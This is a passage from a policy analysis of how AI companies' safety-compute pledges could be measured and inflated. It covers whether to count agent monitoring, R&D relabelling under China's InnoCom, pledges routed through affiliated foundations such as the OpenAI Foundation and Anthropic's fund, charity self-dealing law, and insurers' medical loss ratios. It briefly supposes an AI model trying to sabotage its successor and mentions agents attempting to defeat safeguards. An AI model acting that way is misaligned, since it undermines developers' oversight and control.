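### Whether monitoring should count

Monitoring arguably should count because it reduces risk now. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, which are much of what people fear from AI agents. Monitoring also takes chips away from other work. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in an interview that Zvi quotes, that OpenAI had moved a lot of computing power to the new monitoring and to alignment research. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the overhead, according to Constantin, so the company initially bears the cost. If a pledge excluded monitoring, a company short of chips might prioritise experiments that count towards the pledge over monitoring.

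One argument against counting monitoring as safety work is that it is a running cost of building and selling AI agents. It grows as a company trains and deploys more of them, so if it counted, the fastest-growing companies would report the most safety compute. OpenAI requires monitoring for certain training runs, so the overhead is part of the compute those runs need. Researchers also learn little about how to align the next model from a monitor that finds nothing for a year. Altman himself distinguishes alignment research from the monitoring systems.

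Whether monitoring counts as safety work depends on the pledge. A company that promises to reduce the risks of its present systems can fairly count it. If the company instead promises research, it can count the compute for inventing and testing monitors but not for running them continuously. In either case, it could report monitoring on a separate line, as US health insurers do with spending on quality improvement, so that readers could include or exclude it.

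### What firms do when a threshold pays

A company that falls just short of a promised share may be tempted to count other work as safety work. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, measured how firms responded to a similar temptation under InnoCom, a programme that cuts the profit tax of high-tech firms whose R&D spending exceeds a set share of sales. From 2008 the threshold was 3% for large firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones, and firms that qualified paid 15% instead of the standard 25%.

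A threshold like this makes the last bit of R&D spending needed to reach it very valuable. A large firm with sales of 1,000 million yuan, profits of 100 million and R&D spending of 29 million could reach 3% by relabelling 1 million of office costs as R&D. If it met the programme's other conditions, it would save 10 million in tax without doing any more research.

Chen and colleagues used tax returns that separate R&D from other administrative expenses, and found a large cluster of firms at the thresholds. To check that the cluster wasn't a quirk of the data, they looked at firms that the tax cut had not affected before 2008, and concluded that the incentive was responsible. They estimated that the programme raised reported R&D in 2011 by 25% among large firms, 17% among medium-sized ones and 10% among small ones. But other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds, as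 one would expect if firms were relabelling them as R&D. The researchers found no evidence that firms also relabelled other kinds of expense or changed the timing of their sales.

The drop shows that relabelling probably happened, but not how much. To estimate the amount, the researchers built a model in which each firm chooses between doing more research and relabelling, based on the cost of each. They fitted the model to the clustering, the drop in other expenses, and the relation between firms' R&D and their productivity. In the fitted model, 24.2% of reported R&D is due to relabelling.

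Firms did this even though they had to pass a special audit to qualify. China's tax authority keeps records of invoices between firms, which makes it hard to invent an expense, but an auditor may not notice that a real expense is in the wrong category. Compute records could have the same weakness. Logs can prove that a job ran on 500 chips for a week without showing whether it was safety research.

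If an AI company relabelled other work as safety at the Chinese rate, its real safety share would be about 15% when it reported 20%. There is no particular reason to expect the same rate, because an AI company neither gets a tax cut for reaching its target nor faces tax inspections. Anthropic's September 2026 figures understate safety work, because the company counted work split evenly between safety and capability as capability. But Anthropic was publishing a measurement, so it had less to gain from a high number than a company reporting against a pledge.

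### Separating research from routine work

Statisticians have had to draw a similar line for decades to measure research spending. National statistical offices use the OECD's *Frascati Manual*, whose 2015 edition sets five criteria. To count as R&D, work must aim at new findings, involve original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and budget, and lead to results that others could reproduce or use. In an example from the 2002 edition, routine blood tests carried out for doctors are not R&D, but a special programme of blood tests for the introduction of a new drug is, even if the same laboratory does both.

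Monitoring also includes both research and routine work. A team that builds a new detector and compares it with the old one on attacks new to both is doing research. Running the detector on every token of a training run is routine, even when it catches something. If it catches a kind of misbehaviour that nobody understands, investigating that misbehaviour may be research. A similar distinction applies to dangerous-capability tests and filters.

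The Frascati criteria do not separate safety research from other research, because an experiment to make a model more capable can meet all five. A pledge of compute for safety research therefore needs a second test, which could be based on the purpose of the work or on its effects. A researcher can easily assert a safety purpose. Effects, which are the basis of Dean and Larsen's test, may be hard to predict before the experiment has run.

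Before each large job, a company could record what question the job is meant to answer, why the answer matters for safety, and whether product teams expect to use the result. It would also need a fixed rule for jobs that serve both safety and capability. If a job of 1,000 chip-hours serves both equally, the company could count all, half or none of those hours, as long as it chooses the rule in advance. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly selected non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be selected, so that readers could judge whether the label fits.

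### From a third of R&D budgets to a quarter of compute

The best-known target for safety spending predates most of this argument over definitions. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024 by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. An R&D budget includes salaries but excludes the cost of serving customers, so a third of it is not a third of compute. If all of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending apart from inference was for R&D, a third of that R&D compute would have cost $1.4 billion, or about 23% of its total compute spending. Including "ethical use" also extends the target well beyond alignment research.

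More recent proposals define safety's share as a percentage of compute. ptd calls for 25% once models reach a set capability score. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would start with a pilot of roughly 5% to 20% of compute for safety and later require, for example, 25%, with at least 70% going to outside customers. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, so safety would get at least five times as much compute, a far more drastic shift than Bengio and Hinton's one-third. IFP, a US think tank, proposes moving resources only after automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. Those resources could go to wider use of AI, safety research or making society more resilient.

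AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results of all work done on the safety compute, and the code too, with some exceptions. A company that used these chips for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so regulators would not have to decide which experiments were really about safety. A company could also meet the safety compute requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

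The group acknowledges that a publication rule may lead companies to keep their best models and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that matter. The proposal lets researchers ask outside auditors for permission to withhold details. It also starts at about 5%, which is low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The group's projection assumes that the 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% directly on capability research. Routine monitoring would fit the publication rule badly because it produces few results to publish and its logs may contain private or sensitive material.

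### Whether inputs say anything about safety

All these targets measure the resources a company puts in. A critic can fairly object that using more compute doesn't necessarily produce more safety, since a well-chosen experiment on a small cluster may achieve more than a wasteful one on a large cluster. Similarly, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a round-up of papers from January 2026, reports that a product filter built from a capable language model can double the cost of inference, whereas small probes that read the model's internal activity add almost nothing to it. Combining the two can reduce both cost and errors.

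In the invented company, halving the compute used for monitoring from 5 units to 2.5 would lower the wide count from 14% to 11.8%, even if the new monitors caught more problems. The narrow count would barely change, so this part of the objection applies mainly to wide definitions.

AI Futures Project accepts much of the criticism. It calls compute shares an imperfect proxy for risk and points out that a fixed percentage doesn't change when a specific danger appears. If a company catches a model trying to sabotage its successor, the company should withdraw the model, whatever share of chips its safety team has. Ideally, the group would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government might require that danger to stay below, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

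But nobody can yet measure that danger well. Assessors would have to rely on judgement, and companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe. Safety cases are another way to judge results, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI models are hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. Compute shares are a cruder measure, but an auditor can check them against records, and cheating is easier to catch.

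Limits on near-term risk may also do little for long-term alignment research, as AI Futures Project concedes, because a company can stay under next month's limit without doing any. A minimum share of compute for research would support that work, provided the company could not count monitoring toward the share.

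## Transfers to affiliated entities and the limits in charity law

A company that pledges money instead of chips can lower the cost of its pledge by giving the money to a foundation it controls. If the foundation's grants come back as payment for the company's computing services, the company gives up much less than it announced, even if every payment is real and properly recorded.

### A $100 million round trip

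Suppose a company pledges $100 million to outside AI safety research and pays the money to its affiliated foundation. The foundation grants $20 million to universities, which can spend it on any research they like. It grants the other $80 million to research groups on condition that they spend it on the company's compute. The groups buy the compute at the company's usual prices, and supplying it costs the company $30 million.

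| Step | Effect on the company | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays the foundation | −$100m | −$100m |
| Foundation makes $20m of free grants | 0 | −$100m |
| Foundation makes $80m of restricted grants | 0 | −$100m |
| Grantees buy the company's compute | +$80m | −$20m |
| Company supplies the compute | −$30m | −$50m |

The headline figure is $100 million and the net cost is $50 million. Net cost is what the pledging group gives up minus what flows back to it. In general, if a fraction *r* of the gift returns as sales, and each dollar of sales costs the company *c* dollars to supply, the net cost of each dollar pledged is 1 − *r*(1 − *c*). Here *r* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.375, which gives 0.5. If the foundation had restricted only $40 million, the net cost would have been $75 million, and if it had restricted everything, $37.5 million.

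The company could have given the same researchers the same help by donating $20 million in cash and supplying the compute free, still at a net cost of $50 million. But it would then have had to put a value on the donated compute, and people could have disputed that value. Giving the researchers cash that they then pay back for compute makes the whole $100 million look like a cash donation.

The $50 million figure may understate the cost of the pledge if the company is short of chips, because it could have sold the same compute to ordinary customers for $80 million. The restricted grants then bring in no extra sales, and the company is $100 million worse off than if it had made no pledge. Sarah Friar's description of compute as the scarcest resource in AI suggests that this might often be the case. If the chips would have stood idle, however, the company gave up no sales, and even the $30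 million may be too high, because it had already paid for the hardware. So $50 million is the cost in the accounts, but the economic cost depends on how the company would otherwise have used the chips. A company that wants credit for the full $100 million should be able to show that it turned customers away.

### Consolidated accounts as a test

Accountants deal with a similar problem when one company owns another, because the two could report large sales by trading with each other. Consolidated accounts treat a parent and everything it controls as a single business, so they exclude payments and debts within the group.

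In the example, the $100 million gift cancels out because the company and the foundation are both inside the group. The group's accounts still show $100 million of grants to outsiders, $80 million of sales to outsiders and $30 million of costs, so the group is $50 million worse off. If the foundation had bought the compute itself and given it to researchers, the $80 million payment would also have cancelled out. The accounts would then show $20 million of grants and $30 million of costs, and the group would still be $50 million worse off.

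Passing the money through outside research groups doesn't change the net cost, but it makes both the grants and the sales look larger. American and international revenue rules generally treat money a business pays its customer as a discount on the sale, unless the customer provides something distinct in return. A grant that the customer has to spend with the company looks very much like such a discount.

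A company's published accounts may leave out some of its affiliates, however. Under US standards, a company's consolidated accounts usually exclude a charity that it sponsors, because it owns no part of the charity. A pledge therefore needs to define its own group, made up of the company and all its affiliates (entities that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it). A transfer should count only if it leaves this group and doesn't return.

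### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI finished reorganising itself in October 2025, its original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit). The Foundation, a charity, kept control of the company and received shares then worth about $130 billion, with more to come if the company reaches a valuation milestone, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) by board chair Bret Taylor. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) gives the stake as 26%.

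Taylor's reason for this form is that the charity's resources grow with the business. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon gave a more practical reason in the company's write-up of a members' event that week. He called access to compute the biggest bottleneck in advancing AI and said the new structure made it easier to raise money for compute. Joshua Achiam, the head of mission alignment, said the Foundation could now start funding work on diseases and AI resilience much sooner.

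The Foundation began with a $25 billion commitment to those two areas. "AI resilience" is its name for helping society cope with the risks of AI, and it includes research on making models safe. The commitment has no deadline. OpenAI declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy a timeline, and a footnote in Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, says only "in the years ahead". (Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience programme.)

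In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes, according to Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. Some of that is an early instalment of the $25 billion, so the two figures can't be added together. Even if all of it counted, the larger commitment would take 25 years to meet at $1 billion a year. The Foundation says it is ramping up quickly, though, and the nonprofit gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, according to tax filings cited by Beaty (2026) in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*.

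By early October 2026 the Foundation had announced, or was finalising, a little over $500 million since the March update:

- $100 million for life sciences in April, and more than $130 million for AI resilience that Zaremba described as close to final
- $9.5 million in June for community organisations, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026)
- $100 million for the Common Health Coalition, a group of health organisations, announced by Makanju, in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*
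- more than $125 million for scientific datasets, described by Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*
- $50 million for 163 community nonprofits, listed in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)

These are commitments, and some of the money may take years to reach the recipients, but the recipients are outside organisations. The terms of the community grants are nearly the opposite of a round trip, because the grants are unrestricted and OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) told applicants that their choice of AI provider would not affect funding decisions. A grantee might still choose to buy ChatGPT subscriptions, as it might with money from any funder.

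### What the Foundation plans to do about compute

Neither the $25 billion commitment nor the $1 billion target includes a promise of compute, and neither announcement sets terms for buying it. There is no documented case of the Foundation buying compute from OpenAI's business.

The Foundation intends to arrange access to compute for itself and its grantees. A job advertisement, OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources*, describes a team that will secure "AI resources", meaning the work that AI systems can do, for both. One new staff member will manage the relationship with OpenAI's business, including access to models, tokens and "compute arrangements", and look into buying or renting compute from other suppliers. According to another advertisement, OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the Foundation expects safety grantees to make increasing use of these resources.

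The advertisement leaves open whether the plan would become a round trip or provide researchers with free or cheap compute. It also asks the new staff to study whether grantees would get more from AI resources than from cash, which is sensible to find out before handing out credits. In some cases there are good reasons to buy from OpenAI. A group testing whether OpenAI's models are safe needs access to them, and a large buyer may get better terms than a small laboratory could.

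If the Foundation paid OpenAI the $80 million from the invented example for compute that costs $30 million to supply, the group as a whole would spend only $30 million. But the Foundation owns only 26% of the company, so about $13 million of the $50 million profit (before tax) would belong to it and $37 million to the other shareholders. The charity would have spent a net $67 million, more than half of which would have gone to private investors and staff.

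The OpenAI Foundation would be negotiating such a deal with a company that has nearly the same board. The Foundation calls itself a separate nonprofit that "operates independently" of the business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found in January 2026 that the two boards shared all but one member. The Foundation could still operate independently if separate staff make the grants, but the people who approve the price it pays would also be responsible for the seller's revenue.

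California handled a similar problem differently in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies and their charitable assets went to new foundations governed separately from the companies. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation draws this comparison in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. An independent foundation would have no reason to favour the old company as a supplier. But it would also have no control over the company, and OpenAI presents such control as the main safeguard of its mission.

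### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced on October 18, 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its shareholders approve. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’* calls it "a new entity within the company".

Anthropic's stated reason is that it wants the flexibility to make large donations to ordinary nonprofits and also to pay particular groups of people directly, such as those whose work AI disrupts. American charities can pay individuals too, but they have to show that the payments serve a charitable purpose, which is harder for broad payments to people who are not in need. Anthropic also says in the post that The National quotes that the share of the company going to the public good can rise as it grows.

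The board may, but need not, add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic has not yet disclosed the baseline, how it will calculate the milestones, or whether there is a ceiling, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. If the company reaches three times the baseline, the fund could hold 13% or 9% of the shares, depending on the calculation. The company would pass four milestones if each step is half of the baseline (at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the baseline), but only two if each step is 50% above the last (at 1.5 and 2.25 times).

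Under the consolidation test, Anthropic gives up nothing when it moves the shares, because accountants treat a company's shares held by its own subsidiary as shares it has not issued to anyone outside. The net cost begins when the fund gives away the shares or the cash from selling them, and Anthropic has published no timetable for that. Until then, the company controls the 5% as a reserve. The seven co-founders would in turn direct 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, including the election of some directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which describes the draft prospectus for the company's planned share sale.

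Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes. The new fund accounts for only a quarter of this. The rest comes from the co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their own equity and from a scheme in which the company matches employees' donations of shares. Gifts by founders and employees do leave the group, but they are mostly personal, so counting the full 20% as the company's own contribution overstates what the company gives.

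Nothing published so far indicates that the fund will provide compute. Anthropic says it will keep its safety research and its Claude discounts for nonprofits in the business rather than the fund, because they also serve commercial aims. This separation is useful because it stops the company from counting discounts as the fund's giving. But Anthropic has not yet published rules on who can receive the fund's money. The only restriction it has announced, according to The Straits Times, is that the fund's equity will not go to lobbying or political giving. Nothing yet prevents the fund from making a grant that the recipient must spend on Claude.

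### Self-dealing: the American rule against buying from a donor

American tax law has a strict rule against the round trip, but it applies only to private foundations, which are charities that typically get their money from one person, family or company. Section 4941 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes "self-dealing" between a private foundation and its "disqualified persons". The term covers the foundation's large donors, its managers, their close relatives, and companies in which these people hold more than 35% of the votes.

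A private foundation can't buy goods or services from these people at any price, with a narrow exception for reasonable pay for personal services such as legal work. If the foundation in the example were a private foundation, buying compute from its donor would break the rule even at half the market rate. Congress chose a flat ban because the Internal Revenue Service had found it hard to prove that a price between related parties was unfair.

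The donor has to pay a tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year the deal stands. On $80 million of compute, that is $8 million a year. If the donor still doesn't undo the deal, a second tax of 200%, or $160 million, applies. Managers who knowingly approved the deal can owe smaller amounts.

Sending the money through outside research groups would probably not avoid the ban. Section 4941 covers both direct and indirect deals, and any use of the foundation's assets for a disqualified person's benefit. Treasury regulations allow incidental benefits, such as the good publicity a donor gets from a grant, but a guarantee of $80 million in sales seems much more than incidental. The case for a violation would be much weaker if the foundation gave the groups unrestricted money and some of them chose on their own to buy the donor's compute.

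The law makes an exception for goods, services and facilities that a donor supplies free of charge, as long as the foundation uses them only for charitable purposes. A company can therefore give its private foundation as much compute as it likes, but can't sell it any. In the example, the company would give $20 million in cash and donate the compute, at the same net cost of $50 million. The researchers would lose nothing, but the company could no longer announce a gift of $100 million in cash. A compute pledge could adopt the same rule without any change in the law, by counting compute from an affiliate only when the affiliate supplies it free and the company reports it separately from money.

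### The payout rule and donor-advised funds

Section 4942 requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5% of the value of its investments for each year, and gives it until the end of the following year to do so. A grant to an organisation that the foundation or its disqualified persons control counts only if the recipient pays out the full amount for charitable purposes by the end of its own next tax year, on top of any payout it must make itself. The recipient must also give the foundation records to prove it did so.

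Suppose a private foundation with $2 billion of investments must pay out about $100 million and gives it to a research institute with the same board. The foundation gets credit for the full amount if the institute grants it all to universities before the deadline, but gets none if the institute keeps the money. This rule applies the consolidation test and adds a deadline. Neither AI company's equity commitment has an equivalent rule.

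Donor-advised funds weaken the payout rule. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, often one that an investment firm set up. The donor gives up legal ownership of the money but advises the charity on where it should go, and the charity nearly always follows the advice. A private foundation's transfer into such an account counts towards the 5% immediately, because the charity is independent of the foundation. Federal law sets no deadline for paying the money out, so a foundation can satisfy the payout rule before any working charity has received a dollar.

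The National Philanthropic Trust, which runs donor-advised funds, estimated that such funds held about $250 billion in 2023 and granted about $55 billion that year. Those totals include money from all donors, so they don't show how much private foundations moved into the funds to meet their payout requirement. Defenders of the funds point out that the average account pays out far more than 5% a year. But that average can include accounts that pay out nothing for a decade, and a foundation that wants to delay its giving would presumably use its account that way.

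Congress did not pass either of two proposals to close this route. The Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, which Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced in 2021, would have restricted foundations' use of donor-advised funds to meet their required payout. The Treasury under President Biden proposed counting a foundation's transfer to such a fund only if the fund paid the money out by the end of the following year, which would have extended the existing rule for transfers to controlled charities.

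Donor-advised funds are mainly useful to a company for delaying grants. A company could not safely use one to finance its own sales. If a donor recommends a grant that brings it more than an incidental benefit, section 4967 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes a tax of 125% of the benefit.

### Which rules bind the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The self-dealing ban and 5% payout rule for private foundations therefore don't apply to it. Five per cent of $130 billion would be $6.5 billion a year, compared with the $1 billion it expects to invest. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a grant-maker in California, objects to an organisation of this size calling itself a foundation while having no duty to distribute its resources. OpenAI could reply that almost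 all the money is in one company's shares, and that selling billions of dollars' worth each year would shrink the stake that funds its future giving. Private-foundation status would also cause a more basic problem, because section 4943 generally stops a private foundation and its disqualified persons from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares.

Public charities face a weaker rule, section 4958, on "excess benefit transactions". It lets a charity buy from an insider as long as it doesn't overpay. If the market price of the compute in the example were $60 million and the charity paid $80 million, the insider would have to return the extra $20 million with interest and pay a 25% tax on the $20 million, which is $5 million. If the market price were $80 million, the insider would owe nothing, and the company could announce the full $100 million. The price is also presumed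 fair if board members without a conflict of interest approve the deal, compare it with similar ones and record their reasons. OpenAI could have difficulty finding enough members without a conflict because its boards almost entirely overlap.

Section 4958 might not cover a purchase from OpenAI's business, because it applies to people and organisations with substantial influence over the charity, and here the charity formally controls the company. The self-dealing ban has a similar gap. Congress wrote it mainly for donors who control foundations, and a company doesn't become a disqualified person just because a foundation controls it. A more general rule would still apply. A charity can lose its tax exemption if it serves private interests more than incidentally, and repeatedly overpaying a company that outsiders mostly own might qualify. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also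 attached conditions to the 2025 restructuring.

| Rule | Private foundation | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchases from large donors or managers (4941) | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 5% yearly payout (4942) | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| No overpaying insiders (4958) | Stricter ban applies instead | Applies, but may not cover OpenAI's business | Does not apply |

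None of the three rules applies to Anthropic's fund, because it isn't a charity. The company presumably can't claim a charitable deduction until the fund gives something to a charity, so the public isn't subsidising the reserve as it does a foundation's endowment. That makes the lighter regulation easier to defend. But because the charity rules don't apply, the fund's limits will be whatever Anthropic writes into its governance documents.

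Outsiders would learn of a purchase from an affiliate slowly, if at all. A public charity has to report dealings with related organisations in its annual tax return, so a large purchase of compute from OpenAI should appear there. With the usual extension, a return for 2026 can be filed as late as November 2027. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who specialises in nonprofits, told Beaty that these forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission. Anthropic's fund will not file a charity's return. If Anthropic sells shares to the public as planned, any payments between the fund and the company will cancel out in its consolidated accounts. Investors would then see the group's total spending, but probably not whether a particular grant had returned to the company as sales of Claude.

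## How insurance and banking rules treat payments within a group

US health insurers and banks can do business with their own affiliates within limits, whereas a US private foundation can't buy anything from its large donors. The rule for health insurers is the closest legal counterpart to a pledged share of compute, because it requires them to spend a fixed percentage of a defined base on a defined purpose.

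### The medical loss ratio

Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, a health insurer must spend at least 80% of its premiums on medical care and quality improvement, or 85% for plans it sells to large employers. The percentage it spends is its medical loss ratio. In the simplest case, as Kirchhoff (2014) explains in *Medical Loss Ratio Requirements Under the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, an insurer that collects $100,000 and spends $85,000 on care has a ratio of 85%. The legal formula, set out in eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, is a little more complicated:

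ratio = (claims + quality improvement) ÷ (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

Regulators also adjust the base for payments that spread the cost of unusually sick customers among insurers, and they give small insurers some leeway because a few expensive patients can swing their ratios. Since 2014 they have calculated rebates from a three-year average, according to Mark Farrah Associates' *A Brief Summary of the 2024 Health Insurance Medical Loss Ratio*, so an insurer gains little by moving a payment from one year to another.

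Claims are what the insurer pays doctors, hospitals and pharmacies for treating its customers. Under the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, they include capitation payments, which give doctors a fixed sum per patient however much treatment the patient needs. Quality improvement includes programmes to keep patients from having to return to hospital. Advertising, profit and most administration count as neither.

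Insurers report these figures to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency. The form's six parts run from premiums and claims to the rebate calculation and the methods for dividing up expenses. Under CMS's *Filing Instructions for the 2025 MLR Reporting Year*, an insurer files one form for each state and can't put the same expense in two categories. If an expense benefits several affiliates, the insurer must divide it among them in proportion. CMS makes the filings public and estimates that a response takes 63 hours on average.

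CMS reviews the forms for omissions and doubtful figures, and compares them with what insurers report to their states. It also examines some insurers in depth, using procedures it wrote with state insurance commissioners to test every reported item, according to CMS's *MLR Examinations*. It has published 13 of these examinations for the 2017 reporting year. In one, CMS found numerous errors in the form filed by the insurer Network Health Plan, including some that affected customers' rebates.

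An insurer that falls below the minimum owes its customers the difference as a rebate. For example, an insurer that collects $1,000 million in premiums after taxes and fees, and spends $760 million on claims and $10 million on quality improvement, has a ratio of 77%. That is three points below the 80% minimum, so it owes $30 million. *Provider-sponsored insurers, medical loss ratios, and quality ratings in ACA marketplaces* reports that 5.1 million people with individual policies received rebates in 2025, averaging $233 each. That comes to about $1.2 billion.

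### How profit can count as care

Now suppose the insurer's parent company also owns clinics, and $200 million of the claims are payments to them. The insurer agrees to pay the clinics 15% more for the same treatment.

| $ million | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums after taxes and fees | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims from outside providers | 560 | 560 |
| Claims from the group's clinics | 200 | 230 |
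| Quality improvement | 10 | 10 |
| Medical loss ratio | 77% | 80% |
| Administration | 150 | 150 |
| Rebate to customers | 30 | 0 |
| Insurer's profit | 50 | 50 |
| Clinics' extra profit | 0 | 30 |

The insurer makes the same profit as before, the clinics make $30 million more, and customers lose their rebate without getting any more care. In consolidated accounts, the payment to the clinics would cancel out and the $30 million would show up as profit. But the insurer calculates the ratio from its own accounts, in which the payment is a medical cost.

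The group can gain even more if the insurer has few competitors, because competition would normally stop the insurer from raising premiums to cover an inflated bill from its own clinics. At an 80% minimum, each extra dollar of claims lets the insurer charge $1.25 more in premiums without owing a rebate.

Capitation, which means paying a fixed sum per patient, makes the manoeuvre simpler. If an insurer paid its own medical group 85% of premiums to look after its customers, its ratio would be about 85% however little the group spent on them. Capitation can also be useful, because doctors who get a fixed sum have no financial reason to order needless procedures. Fierce Healthcare's *Experts say vertically integrated insurers, providers may be able to skirt medical* reports that payments not tied to particular claims rose sharply in several states in 2023, and that consultants see this as either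 an effort to improve incentives or a way around the ratio.

Insurers that own pharmacy benefit managers, which negotiate drug prices and pay pharmacies, have similar opportunities. The three largest managers belong to the same groups as UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Cigna, according to Brookings' *Related businesses and preservation of Medicare’s Medical Loss Ratio rules*. Since the 2022 reporting year, CMS has required insurers to subtract from their claims any drug-company discounts that the manager keeps. But a manager can still pay a pharmacy in its own group more than it would pay an independent one, and the excess looks like part of the drug's cost.

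The US think tank FREOPP says that payments to providers count in full under the ratio rules, and that the rules don't test whether an unrelated buyer would pay an affiliate's price. An examiner who finds a real bill for a real visit at the contract price would therefore have no reason to object.

### UnitedHealthcare and Optum

The largest test case is UnitedHealth Group, which owns both the insurer UnitedHealthcare and Optum, a business with more than 90,000 employed or affiliated doctors. Becker's Payer Issues' *Viewpoint* reports that the group's revenue from internal dealings grew from $58.5 billion to $136.4 billion over five years. It also cites a 2022 Brookings analysis that found payments to affiliates could make up 20% to 71% of a plan's spending in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. These figures show the volume of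 internal dealings a group could reprice, but not whether it overpays its affiliates.

*UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* (Arnold and Fulton, 2025) compares UnitedHealthcare's prices with those of Aetna, Cigna and Blue Cross Blue Shield, using data that federal rules now require insurers to publish. The sample had 385,434 prices from 21,458 practices in 28 metropolitan areas, covering 14 common billing codes, according to *Optum physicians are paid 17% more than peers* (Becker's ASC Review).

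Their main result, 17%, comes from dividing two ratios. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 62% more than its rivals did, and paid other practices 38% more than its rivals did. Dividing 1.62 by 1.38 gives 1.17. This removes any tendency of UnitedHealthcare to pay everyone more, or of Optum's doctors to charge everyone more, and leaves the extra that UnitedHealthcare pays to Optum in particular.

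In markets where UnitedHealthcare had at least 25% of customers, the gap was 61%. The researchers had expected a larger gap in these markets because a dominant insurer is more likely to fall below the legal minimum share of premiums spent on care, whereas strong competition already forces an insurer to spend most of its premiums that way. In Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey*, Daniel Arnold says he thinks the ratio rule explains the result. UnitedHealthcare may also want to weaken independent practices by paying Optum more than it pays them, but he considers this motive less important at present.

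UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it pays Optum in line with other providers, and that the study "cherry-picks data and is flat-out wrong." It also objected to the study's funders, Arnold Ventures and the Commonwealth Fund, and argued that it couldn't offer competitive plans if it paid Optum 17% more. That argument is somewhat persuasive for competitive markets, but the payment gap was largest where UnitedHealthcare faced less competition.

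The company's complaint about the data has more merit. UnitedHealthcare's payments to Optum made up less than 0.2% of the sample, or fewer than about 770 prices, and the researchers acknowledged that the results might not apply to other services. The study also covers a single point in time, and prices alone can't show that UnitedHealthcare would otherwise have owed rebates. Arnold doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law, according to Brown University School of Public Health (2025).

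A study of outpatient surgery centres in the September 2026 issue of *Health Affairs* points the other way. Becker's ASC Review's *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures* gives average facility fees from 2023 for two procedures:

| | UnitedHealthcare paid | Rivals paid | UnitedHealthcare ÷ rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthroscopy, own centres | $4,401 | $5,840 | 0.75 |
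| Arthroscopy, other centres | $5,463 | $7,149 | 0.76 |
| Colonoscopy, own centres | $1,690 | $3,315 | 0.51 |
| Colonoscopy, other centres | $2,618 | $3,502 | 0.75 |

Applying Arnold and Fulton's ratio of ratios to these averages shows that UnitedHealthcare pays its own centres about 1% less than expected for arthroscopy and 32% less for colonoscopy. A group that wanted to raise its medical loss ratio would pay its own centres more than expected. The calculation is cruder than theirs because it doesn't adjust for differences between markets, but it makes a general policy of overpaying affiliates seem unlikely.

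Research on Medicare Advantage is also mixed. Mackleby and colleagues (2026), in *Most hospitals with vertically integrated MA plans charge similar prices*, found that hospitals charged plans in their own group 5.3% more on average for the same procedure, though most charged affiliated and unaffiliated plans similar prices. A working paper described in Brown University School of Public Health's *When UnitedHealth bought doctor practices, Medicare Advantage spending rose* (2026) found that spending rose after UnitedHealth bought practices, while care stayed the same. But spending can rise because of higher prices, more visits or a change in how doctors record illness, and only higher prices would match the invented insurer's table.

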